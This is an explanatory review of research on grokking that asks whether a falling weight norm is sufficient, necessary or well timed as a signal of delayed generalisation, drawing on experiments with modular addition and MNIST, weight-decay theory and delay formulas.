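# Does a Falling Weight Norm Signal Grokking? Sufficiency, Necessity and Timing

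## What are grokking, weight norm and weight decay, and what is in dispute?

Grokking is a pattern in which some neural networks fit their training examples almost perfectly, keep failing on other examples of the same task for a long time afterwards, and then begin to get those right too, with no change to the data or the training procedure. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Researchers keep some of the data out of training, and the network's accuracy on that data is its test accuracy (called "validation accuracy" in some papers). A network with high test accuracy is said to generalise.

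One popular explanation of the delay is based on the overall size of the weights. In several well-known experiments, the weights shrink at about the time test accuracy climbs. Researchers dispute whether the shrinking causes the climb, merely accompanies it, or isn't needed at all. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a split between work reporting that networks grok when the weights reach a particular overall size and work holding that size is not the variable that matters. Definitions can clear up the part of this dispute that comes from loose use of "necessary", "sufficient" and "weight decay", but part of it is a real disagreement about how networks behave.

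### The first report and the two standard experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of binary operations such as addition or division modulo 97 (arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97). The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely changed before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

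Power and colleagues used no weight decay, the rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, for this run because they wanted to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They report this in an appendix, and later discussion often misses it. Most of their other experiments did use weight decay, and it helped considerably. On a table of permutations, adding it cut the amount of training data needed by more than half compared with most other changes they tried. The 2022 results therefore support the claim that weight decay helps, but not that it is required, since the run in the most famous picture of grokking didn't use it.

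Most later work on the question uses one of two setups. The first is modular addition: given a and b, predict the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. Test accuracy rose to near 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data. They also found that the network had learned to turn each number into a rotation and add the rotations. Unlike a stored list of answers, this method works for pairs outside the training data. Other researchers replace the transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network made of stacked layers. Truong and colleagues used a two-layer MLP with moduli from 29 to 97.

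The second setup uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Networks trained on MNIST in the usual way do not grok. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking in a small MLP, three layers deep and 200 units wide, by making two changes. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied all the initial weights by a constant larger than one (9, in one set of runs). The network then fitted the 1,000 images quickly and improved on the test images much later.

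The MNIST experiments start with enlarged weights, which limits what their results can show. The enlargement gives training a large excess to remove, so it is unsurprising if removing it turns out to be important. The modular addition setup doesn't need enlarged weights, so it is the fairer test of whether shrinking the weights matters in general.

### Putting a time on the two events

To speak of a delay one needs two moments. The memorisation time is the first step at which training accuracy passes a stated threshold, and the grokking time is the first step at which test accuracy does. With the thresholds that Truong and colleagues chose,

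$$T_{\text{mem}} = \min\{t : A_{\text{train}}(t) \ge 0.99\}, \qquad T_{\text{grok}} = \min\{t : A_{\text{test}}(t) \ge 0.9\}.$$

Thresholds differ between papers. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) sets both thresholds at 0.99, which can only make the grokking time later. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) labels a run as grokking if training and test accuracy both end above 90%. This criterion doesn't require a delay, so a network that generalised at once would also meet it.

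*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) follows the natural convention of calling the time infinite if accuracy never reaches the threshold. Experiments have to end, however, so "did not generalise" in an experimental paper means "did not generalise before training stopped". The division run of 2022, for example, would have been recorded as a failure if it had ended at step 100,000, the limit for most of the other experiments in the same paper.

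### The weight norm and the rule that shrinks weights

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squares of all the network's weights:

$$\|W\| = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_N^2}.$$

The norm is the distance from the origin to the point whose coordinates are the N weights. Papers also differ in how they compute it. Nanda and colleagues plotted the sum of squares without taking the root, which rises and falls at the same times as the norm. Truong and colleagues left out the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), by Manir and Rupa, uses the root mean square, which divides the sum by N before taking the root. One paper can therefore report a norm of about 55 at the grokking time and another a norm of about 0.02 without any conflict.

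Weight decay belongs to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Nearly all the experiments in this area use Adam, which scales the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's past gradients, or AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced AdamW. As implemented in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, part of a widely used software library, each step first shrinks every weight and then applies Adam's update:

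$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\lambda w, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta u.$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay setting, and u the scaled gradient that Adam computes from the loss. The learning rate multiplies λ, so even λ = 1 shrinks the weights slowly when η is small. With λ = 1 and η = 0.001, the values used for modular addition in 2023, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. With weight decay alone, the weights would halve in about 693 steps.

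An older method adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared norm. The two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent, after a rescaling by the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that they differ under Adam. Adam scales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others, whereas AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate.

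None of this guarantees that the norm goes down. Norm decline is an observation about a run, and weight decay is only one of the influences on it. Writing out the square of the norm before and after one step, and dropping terms in η², gives

$$\|W_{t+1}\|^2 - \|W_t\|^2 \approx -2\eta\left(\lambda \|W_t\|^2 + W_t \cdot u_t\right).$$

The first term in the bracket comes from weight decay and always lowers the norm. The second comes from the loss and can have either sign. While the network is fitting its training data, larger weights often reduce the loss, which makes the second term negative. If it outweighs the first, the norm rises despite weight decay. Liu and colleagues observed such a rise when they trained the standard modular addition transformer with a weight decay of 1. The norm rose first, peaked during overfitting, and ended below its initial value once the network had generalised.

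The norm can also fall with λ set to zero. Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, worked out a case exactly, though not in a study of grokking. They took simple networks whose output z grows with the square of the weights, and trained them by plain gradient descent on a single example with target 0. Each step then changes the norm by

$$\|W_{t+1}\|^2 = \|W_t\|^2 + \eta z_t^2(\eta H_t - 4),$$

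where H measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights. As long as ηH stays below 4 and the output is not yet zero, the norm falls at every step, and the training rule contains no weight decay whatever.

### Sufficient, necessary, signal, cause

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows whenever the condition holds, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient, because some places have both but no people. For norm decline and generalisation, there are four kinds of training run, depending on whether the norm declines and whether the model generalises.

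| | Network generalises | Network does not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Norm falls | Compatible with both claims | Refutes "a falling norm is sufficient" |
| Norm does not fall | Refutes "a falling norm is necessary" | Compatible with both claims |

One solid counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, but no number of compatible runs can prove one. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracks the norm in 20 configurations. In all 14 with a real gap between the times of memorisation and generalisation, the norm is lower at generalisation. But the configurations came from groups sorted by grokking time, so every one of them had generalised. The sample therefore can't test whether a falling norm is sufficient, because it excludes networks whose norm falls but which then fail to generalise. It could have included a network that generalised without a falling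 norm, so finding none is some evidence that the fall is necessary.

Whether the norm falls also depends on when measurement starts and ends. In the transformer run from *Omnigrok*, the norm rises and then falls, so it would be higher just after memorisation than at the start of training. For a claim about delayed generalisation, the sensible interval runs from the memorisation time to the grokking time.

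A signal is a quantity that an observer can measure during training and that helps predict whether, or when, test accuracy will jump. It is weaker than a sufficient condition because it can occasionally fail and still be useful. It also need not cause the jump, just as a falling barometer can predict a storm without causing it. Nanda and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call progress measures, which must come before the jump and be causally linked to it.

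The norm is a cause if changing it, with everything else held equal, changes whether or when the network generalises. Establishing this requires an intervention, such as a norm clamp, which rescales the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value. Observing undisturbed runs is not enough. A cause of the timing doesn't have to be necessary or sufficient for generalisation. For example, in one of the 2022 experiments, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the training set was near the smallest size at which the network still generalised.

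### Three claims that sound alike

The simplest claim is that the weight norm must fall before a network can generalise late. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) comes close to this claim. It attributes the late jump in generalisation to a slow reduction of the norm under weak weight decay in the cases it analyses, but this does not imply that every network needs such a reduction. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports runs in which the norm rose throughout and the network still grokked.

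Another claim is that the norm must reach a certain level, whether it rises or falls to get there. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues describe generalising solutions as lying near a shell at a particular distance from the origin. On this view, the norm does not have to fall if the network starts at the right distance. In their toy experiment, a network with initial weights at half the standard size generalised quickly at all three weight decay settings, including zero. A norm could also fall for a long time without reaching the required level. Recent measurements do find a fairly narrow range within a given setup. Truong and colleagues recorded norms between 54.8 and 56.4 at the grokking time for modulus 59, across training sets from 30% to 65% of all pairs. However, the norm at grokking rose from about 49 to about 63 as they reduced the weight decay setting from 3 to 0.3. A conjecture in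 *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* combines level with direction, since it holds that generalisation comes when the norm has dropped to between 0.3 and 0.5 of its value at memorisation, a loss of at least half.

Researchers also disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning anything that discourages a network from merely fitting its training data. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with Adam on addition modulo 31 grokked at every nonzero weight decay setting up to 0.003 but failed to generalise within 15,000 epochs at zero. At 0.01 they could not even fit the training set. The division run of 2022 and a proof by Gning and Dohmatob count against a general requirement. The proof concerns a model simple enough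 to solve, with one informative input and many uninformative ones. In that model, grokking can occur without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which proposes a different way to speed up grokking, also describes weight decay as something that speeds up grokking but isn't necessary for it. The failures to grok without weight decay are best read as results about particular setups and training budgets.

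These claims are easy to confuse. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that weight decay is "necessary but not sufficient for grokking". In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) concluded that a falling weight norm is a sufficient but not necessary signal of grokking. These conclusions are compatible because weight decay is a training rule and a falling norm is an observed quantity. As the equations above show, either can be present without the other.

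### Why coming first proves neither

In the runs that Tan and Huang plotted, the weight norm usually began to fall before test accuracy rose sharply, and they took this order as a hint that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking. That does not follow, because the plotted runs all grokked, and a falling norm is sufficient only if every run in which it falls goes on to grok.

An event can precede every recorded case of grokking without guaranteeing that grokking will follow. Memorisation, for example, comes before grokking by definition. Yet Power and colleagues found that their networks memorised some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, but never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

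Seeing the weight norm fall before generalisation doesn't establish that the fall is necessary, either. Weight decay might lower the norm in each run as soon as the training loss is small, while something else, such as the gradual build-up of the rotation method in modular addition, produces the generalisation. The fall would then come first in every plot without contributing to generalisation, and only a run without the fall could show this.

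However, time order can count against a claim. If test accuracy jumps in a run while the norm is still at its peak, the later fall cannot have been needed for that jump.

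## Why might a shrinking norm lead to delayed generalisation?

Timing alone cannot show that a falling norm matters for grokking, so the argument also needs a mechanism. Once a network fits its training examples, the training loss barely changes the weights. Weight decay still shrinks them a little at each step, which gradually moves the network from a large-norm solution that memorises to a smaller-norm one that generalises. The delay is the time this takes. *Omnigrok* gave the first detailed version of this argument. Later work gave a reason why the smaller-norm solution should be the one that generalises, and proved that the transition happens under certain conditions.

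### Two loss curves with different shapes

Liu and colleagues separated the size of the weights from their direction. For each norm w, they looked for the direction with the lowest training loss, by training the network with a norm clamp at w. This gives the reduced training loss:

$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{train}}(w) = \min_{\|W\| = w} \ell_{\text{train}}(W).$$

The reduced test loss is the test loss of the same weights, so a landscape with thousands of dimensions becomes two curves over a single variable.

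Plotted against weight norm, the training loss looks like an L. It is high below a certain norm, where the network can't fit the data, and stays close to zero above it, since a network can always carry extra weight in connections that don't affect its output. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point around some norm w_c. Liu and colleagues regard the U as a common empirical pattern and do not claim that it must always hold.

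At weight norms above w_c, the training loss is near zero while the test loss is high. A network that starts there quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training examples. The gradient of the training loss then almost vanishes, and without regularisation the network would stay there. Weight decay slowly reduces the norm, moving the network left along the floor of the L while its test loss falls along the side of the U. A network that starts near w_c, or somewhat below it, doesn't need this slow reduction in norm. According to Liu and colleagues, grokking is rare in ordinary training because standard initial weights are usually no larger than w_c.

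Modular addition is harder to explain, because networks grok it from standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way the network represents its inputs. The later layers have to sort roughly p² separate cases if the internal codes for the numbers are random, but only about p if the codes are in order. The best norm is therefore larger for a random representation than for an ordered one, so a starting norm that suits the random representation is too large for the ordered one. The norm also rises during overfitting, which moves it further from the value that suits the ordered representation.

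They worked this out in a toy model of ordinary addition with two variables, the norm and the "messiness" of the representation. Where the norm is large, the training loss is near zero however messy the codes are, so the codes don't improve and only the norm changes. As the norm falls, the network reaches an edge beyond which it can no longer fit the data with such messy codes. There the loss gradient pushes back against weight decay and also pushes the codes towards order, so the network slides along the edge to the generalising solution. The whole trip takes

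$$t = \frac{L + h\tan\theta}{\eta\lambda},$$

where L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the messiness to remove, and θ is the angle of the edge.

The toy model assumes that all the other weights adjust instantly and that the codes move in a straight line from random to ordered, so it can't represent a real transformer. But it does supply a step missing from the simple explanation, since merely scaling a network down would not teach it to add. In the toy model, shrinkage matters because it makes bad features raise the training loss, and minimising the loss then improves those features.

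### How long the drift takes

If the loss gradient is negligible, weight decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ at every step. Starting from w_0, the norm after t steps is about w_0 e^(−ηλt), and it reaches w_c when

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Liu and colleagues first give the formula with only weight decay in the denominator, then introduce the learning rate when they analyse the toy model.

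For a norm that must halve, this gives the same 693 steps as before at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. With a weight decay of 0.1 the drift takes about 6,930 steps, and with no weight decay it never finishes. The starting norm affects the time much less. With the first settings, a norm that must fall to a quarter needs 1,386 steps, and one that starts a hundred times too large needs about 4,600.

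The drift can take considerably longer than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes the weights can shrink freely in every direction, while the network has to keep fitting its training data as they shrink (there is a worked case further on).

### Testing the inverse relation

The first test was an artificial task in which a student network learned to copy a teacher network. Both had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the student trained on 100 examples for 100,000 steps. Liu and colleagues found that training loss formed an L and test loss a U when plotted against the student's weight norm. Test loss was lowest when the norm was about its usual size at initialisation.

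They then started students at half and at twice that size, with weight decay of 0, 0.03 and 1. The small students all generalised quickly. The large ones did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weight decay of 0.03, and generalised sooner with 1. In a finer sweep of weight decay between 0.03 and 1 for the large students, the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. Weight decay therefore controlled the delay without affecting how quickly the students memorised the training data, as the mechanism requires. However, the runs that grokked started from enlarged weights, as on MNIST.

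The sweep on modular addition used the standard transformer setup, without enlarged weights. The number of steps to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay across roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random initialisations took consistently longer than others, but the relation fitted each one well.

On MNIST, the relation held only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Very high settings interfered with training. At very low settings the networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts, and Liu and colleagues suggest that training itself has some regularising effect. Their runs on a dataset of small molecules support this. With initial weights three times the standard size and no weight decay, the test loss still dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. These results come from the paper that argued for weight decay's role, and they show that weight decay can't be the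 only thing that moves a network towards generalisation.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* ran much larger sweeps on modular addition. It trained small MLPs on addition modulo 23 over an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and one-block transformers over a 42 by 45 grid. In the runs that grokked, test accuracy rose after a time inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, for both architectures. Networks with too low a learning rate or weight decay were still memorising when training ended, while too much weight decay stopped them from generalising or even fitting the training data.

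The inverse relation is therefore well established for modular addition, but it is weak evidence that the norm is what matters, because almost any slow process that weight decay sets in motion will take a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out that models with fixed features, which learn no new representation, follow the same relation. In its own explanation, weight decay prevents the network from fitting its training data exactly, and the remaining error keeps driving the growth of useful features. This growth also takes a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), even though it is driven by the error rather than the size of the weights.

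### Why the generalising solution might need less norm

The landscape picture assumes that good solutions have smaller norms. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offered a reason for this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the raw scores a network gives to each possible answer. A network can contain both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and its logits are then the sum of the two circuits' outputs.

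Once the network answers every training example correctly, cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the correct answer's logit grows relative to the others. Its gradient therefore enlarges each circuit's weights, while weight decay shrinks them, and training settles where the two effects balance. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm, and the more efficient circuit is stronger at the balance point. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and letting the memorising circuit fade, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

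The generalising circuit should be more efficient on large training sets because it doesn't have to change as the training set grows. A circuit that adds by rotation already gives the right answer for a new pair, while a memorising circuit has to store that pair, which requires a larger weight norm. On a very small training set, the memorising circuit can be more efficient because it can store a few answers with a small weight norm. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

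They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and measured the weight norm that memorising and generalising networks needed to produce a given logit. To get networks that could only memorise, they gave the training examples random labels. To get networks that used only the generalising method, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' size came from the trigonometric components that method uses. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of training examples only in the memorising networks. However, the memorising networks varied widely, and the most efficient of them needed a smaller norm than the generalising ones.

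Efficiency alone doesn't explain the delay, because if the generalising circuit formed at once, the network would generalise at once. Varma and colleagues therefore list three ingredients: the network has both a generalising circuit and a non-generalising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. They tested this in a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. With all three ingredients, the test loss fell late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned equally quickly, it fell straight away. The simulation shows that the ingredients are enough to produce delayed generalisation, but it doesn't explain why generalising circuits form slowly in real networks.

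Varma and colleagues ran a better test by predicting two behaviours nobody had reported. First, if a grokked network continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, the memorising circuit becomes the more efficient one, so generalisation should disappear. Test accuracy did drop from near 100% to near zero, at a dataset size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They call this ungrokking. They also predicted late rises to middling accuracy near the critical size, and found at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs.

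In *Omnigrok*, the falling norm leads to generalisation. In the circuit account, weight decay favours replacing one circuit with another, and the total norm falls because the new circuit works with a smaller one. The fall is then partly a result of the same change that raises test accuracy, so there is no reason for it to come much before test accuracy rises. Ungrokking also shows that pressure towards a smaller norm doesn't always favour generalisation, since with too few examples it favours the circuit that memorises.

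Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that it relies on weight decay, since some networks grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent has another, weaker effect that also favours the generalising circuit.

### What theorems establish about the drift

Boursier and colleagues turned the two-stage picture into a theorem. They study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a training loss F with weight decay λ:

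$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\nabla F(W) - \lambda W.$$

The theorem describes what happens as λ approaches zero. In the fast stage, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, and arrive at a point on a connected set M where the gradient of F is zero. In the typical case of a network that can fit its data, this is a set of interpolating solutions. The slow stage becomes visible on the time scale s = λt, where the weights obey

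$$\frac{dW}{ds} = -P_W W.$$

Here P_W keeps only the part of W that points along M. The weights therefore move along the set of solutions in the direction that lowers the norm fastest, and

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 = -\|P_W W\|^2,$$

so in this limit the norm can't rise during the slow stage. One unit of s is a time of 1/λ, or about 1/(ηλ) steps of ordinary gradient descent, which is the same clock as before.

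The theorem assumes that F is three times differentiable, with a well-behaved third derivative, and is free of certain pathologies. Polynomials, exponentials and logarithms are all free of them. It also assumes that the path without weight decay stays bounded, that M is a smooth surface of minima, and that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leads off M.

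The bounded-path assumption excludes many networks, including those that perfectly separate their training examples under cross-entropy, such as the standard modular addition transformer. The loss of these networks keeps falling as their weights grow, so without weight decay the weights grow without bound. Networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, fail the smoothness condition, though Boursier and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained one.

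*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a small example. A model with three weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and should learn to add three numbers, but its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, so the solutions form a plane. Suppose training reaches the plane at (3, 0, 0), where the norm is 3. For the inputs 2, 5 and 1, the model predicts 6, but the right answer is 8. Weight decay then moves the weights along the plane towards (1, 1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, about 1.73. At that point the model adds any three numbers correctly.

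The same example shows how far off the simple delay formula can be. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the weight decay 0.01, so that their product is again 0.001. The weights stay very close to the plane, and their distance from the endpoint is multiplied by 0.999 at each step. The prediction for 2, 5 and 1 first rounds to 8 after about 1,440 steps, when the norm is about 1.82. If the norm could shrink freely, it would fall from 3 to 1.82 in about 500 steps. The drift is slower because the loss keeps the part of the weights that fits the training example from shrinking. The example also shows how a smooth drift can produce an abrupt gain in accuracy, because the prediction changes gradually but counts as correct only once it rounds to the right answer.

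If the rule to learn is instead "three times the first number", the same training example, (1, 1, 1) → 3, still fits. The starting weights (3, 0, 0) are now perfect, and the same drift to a smaller norm moves them away from the correct rule. The training data and the path of the norm are identical in both cases. Boursier and colleagues say that their theorem is about optimisation and does not by itself imply any improvement on test data. For that, they rely on an observed correlation between small norms and good generalisation.

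Their matrix experiment shows that the correlation can be expected when the target is simple in the sense that the norm measures. They hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that three underlying patterns generate all its entries, and trained a model to fill in the gaps. The model soon fitted the visible entries using many patterns. As the norm fell, all but three of the patterns faded and the model filled in the hidden entries correctly. Norm decline helped because in this model a smaller norm tends to mean fewer patterns, and the true matrix has only three.

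*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) shows exactly how a falling norm can differ from improving generalisation in models that are linear in their weights. Moving the weights in some directions leaves every training prediction unchanged, so only weight decay moves them in those directions. Part of this movement changes predictions on new inputs. The rest lowers the norm without changing any prediction, as when weight decay shrinks a weight whose input is always zero. Even the part that affects new inputs may not improve predictions throughout training, because the test loss can fall below its final value and then rise towards it while the norm is still falling.

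The delay in Kim's model, with weight decay applied as in AdamW but plain momentum in place of Adam's scaling, is approximately

$$k \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{d_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where d_0 is the initial distance left to travel in the useful directions and ε is the distance at which the model counts as having arrived. The total norm doesn't appear. In a modular addition experiment, the delay followed the predicted dependence on the training settings almost exactly, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes where the theory gives 1. Kim also lists what the theory leaves out, including grokking without weight decay and the learning of new features.

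The earlier paper *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) does prove that test accuracy jumps in several specific setups when large initial weights are combined with small weight decay. Its result is narrower than the Boursier theorem because it applies to particular architectures and because its guarantees hold as the initial scale grows without limit while weight decay goes to zero.

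### A delay formula based on measured norms

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tie the delay to norms that can be recorded in a run:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\ln\frac{\|W_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|W_{\text{post}}\|^2}\right).$$

W_mem stands for the weights at the memorisation time and W_post for the weights after grokking. The rate γ_eff is ηλ for plain gradient descent and, according to the paper, at least ηλ for AdamW. The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor".

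The formula uses squared norms, and the logarithm of a squared ratio is twice the logarithm of the ratio. But weight decay alone also shrinks the squared norm twice as fast as the norm, at 2ηλ per step, so the two factors of 2 cancel, leaving *Omnigrok*'s formula. With ηλ = 0.001, Truong and colleagues measured a rate of 0.0014 for the squared norm and credited AdamW with speeding up the contraction. But weight decay alone would give 0.002, so the norm was falling more slowly than that, as one would expect if the loss gradient opposed the decay.

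They tested the formula mainly on one-layer transformers trained on half of the addition table modulo 97. These are the results for eight weight decay settings, with ten runs each and a learning rate of 0.001:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking time (steps) | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm after grokking, or late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
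| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – | 232 |

The formula works fairly well for weight decay between 0.1 and 1. If it were exact, the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the squared-norm ratio would be the same in every row. Instead, this value falls from 625 to 434 as weight decay rises tenfold. The failures to grok at 0.001 and 0.01 are little evidence against the formula, because those runs stopped at 15,000 steps and the formula predicts grokking at well over 100,000.

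The row for a weight decay of 2 is harder to reconcile with the theory. The average squared norm was practically the same at both times, so the formula gives a delay of about zero. Yet three runs grokked, after more than 40,000 steps on average. These are averages, so the norm may still have fallen in those three runs, but the distance it has to travel does not explain these results.

The learning rate also complicates this explanation. Cutting it by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, lengthened the mean grokking time by a factor of roughly 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000.

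Rival explanations also predict the inverse relation, so a more specific test is whether the delay follows the norm ratio when learning rate and weight decay stay fixed. When Truong and colleagues increased the modulus from 53 to 127, the average delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585 and the norm ratio also shrank. Across 49 runs, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. This is the best evidence for the logarithmic term, but a larger modulus also means more training examples, and networks grok sooner with more data whether or not the norm is the cause. When the formula was used to forecast the delay soon after memorisation, it was off by 34.6% on average over 60 runs and overestimated the delay in 57 of them.

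The paper also presents a theorem that norm separation is necessary, meaning that under training with weight decay, a delay can occur only if the norm is larger at memorisation than after grokking. The proof assumes that test loss stays above its final value by a fixed margin for as long as the squared norm is clearly above its final level. This assumption already makes generalisation depend on the norm. The theorem adds that if a network can't generalise until its norm is low enough, then a network that generalises late must first have had a norm that was too high. Whether the assumption holds for real networks has to be tested empirically, starting with when the norm begins to fall.

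## Does the norm start to fall before test accuracy rises?

In most published norm curves from the standard setups with weight decay, the norm starts to fall before test accuracy jumps, often by thousands of steps. But the fall tends to begin around the time the network finishes memorising, so it is a better sign that memorisation is over than that generalisation is close. In the standard transformer, the norm falls fastest during the jump.

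### A slow fall, then a steep one

The best-documented curve comes from the standard one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Liu and colleagues saw this network's weight norm rise during overfitting and then fall below its initial value.

Nanda and colleagues trained the same network for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. To follow what the network was learning while test accuracy stayed low, they devised two measures based on its logits. A Fourier transform splits the table of logits into waves of different frequencies, and the finished network's rotation method uses only five of them. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies and a constant are kept, so it falls as the rotation method becomes able to give correct answers by itself. Excluded loss is the training loss with those five frequencies removed, so it rises as the network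 relies more on the rotation method, and less on memorised answers, for its training examples.

These measures, along with the norm, divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Squared norm | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Rises to its peak | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Falls smoothly | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
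| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls sharply | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The norm starts to fall about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops. The generalising circuit forms while the norm is falling gently, before the steep fall. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies, the network's accuracy rose earlier than its ordinary test accuracy. By then the network had largely learned to add, but its memorising components still caused errors on new pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removes these components, which lowers the norm and lets the test loss fall.

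On this account, the steep drop can't build the generalising circuit, because the circuit has already formed by then. The gentler decline before it could still contribute. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay drives circuit formation, since the norm falls throughout that phase. When they trained a network without weight decay, its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. But that experiment removed weight decay itself, so it doesn't establish whether the fall in the norm mattered. The order of events also fits Varma and colleagues' account, in which the norm falls because a more efficient circuit takes over from the memorising one.

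The phase boundaries are approximate because Nanda and colleagues read them off plots of these measures, including the norm. The table therefore can't show which of two events came first if they were only a few hundred epochs apart.

They also repeated the run from four other random initialisations. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times across runs. If the norm also started to fall at the end of memorisation in the other four, it did so at nearly the same time in all five, and an observer could not have predicted from the start of the fall alone which network would grok first.

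Tan and Huang plotted a run of this transformer and one of the MNIST network with enlarged initial weights. They report that the norm usually drops sharply when the network starts to grok, but that the decline usually begins before test accuracy climbs quickly. These findings are compatible because the start of the decline and the sharp drop are different points on the same curve. They also noted that the norm and test accuracy do not change simultaneously, so they looked for measures that change closer to the jump in accuracy. However, two plots are weak evidence of what usually happens.

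### The norm at the moment of grokking

Small MLPs show a similar rise and fall. In the run that Truong and colleagues plotted, the norm peaked near step 340, and the network grokked while the norm was falling. With modulus 59 and their usual settings, networks take roughly 4,000 steps to grok, so a norm that peaks at step 340 falls for most of the run.

They also recorded the norm at grokking while changing one feature of the setup at a time:

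| What changed | Norm at grokking |
|---|---|
| Training set, from 30% to 65% of all pairs (modulus 59) | Between 54.8 and 56.4 |
| Learning rate, over a tenfold range (weight decay 3) | Between 48.7 and 49.1 |
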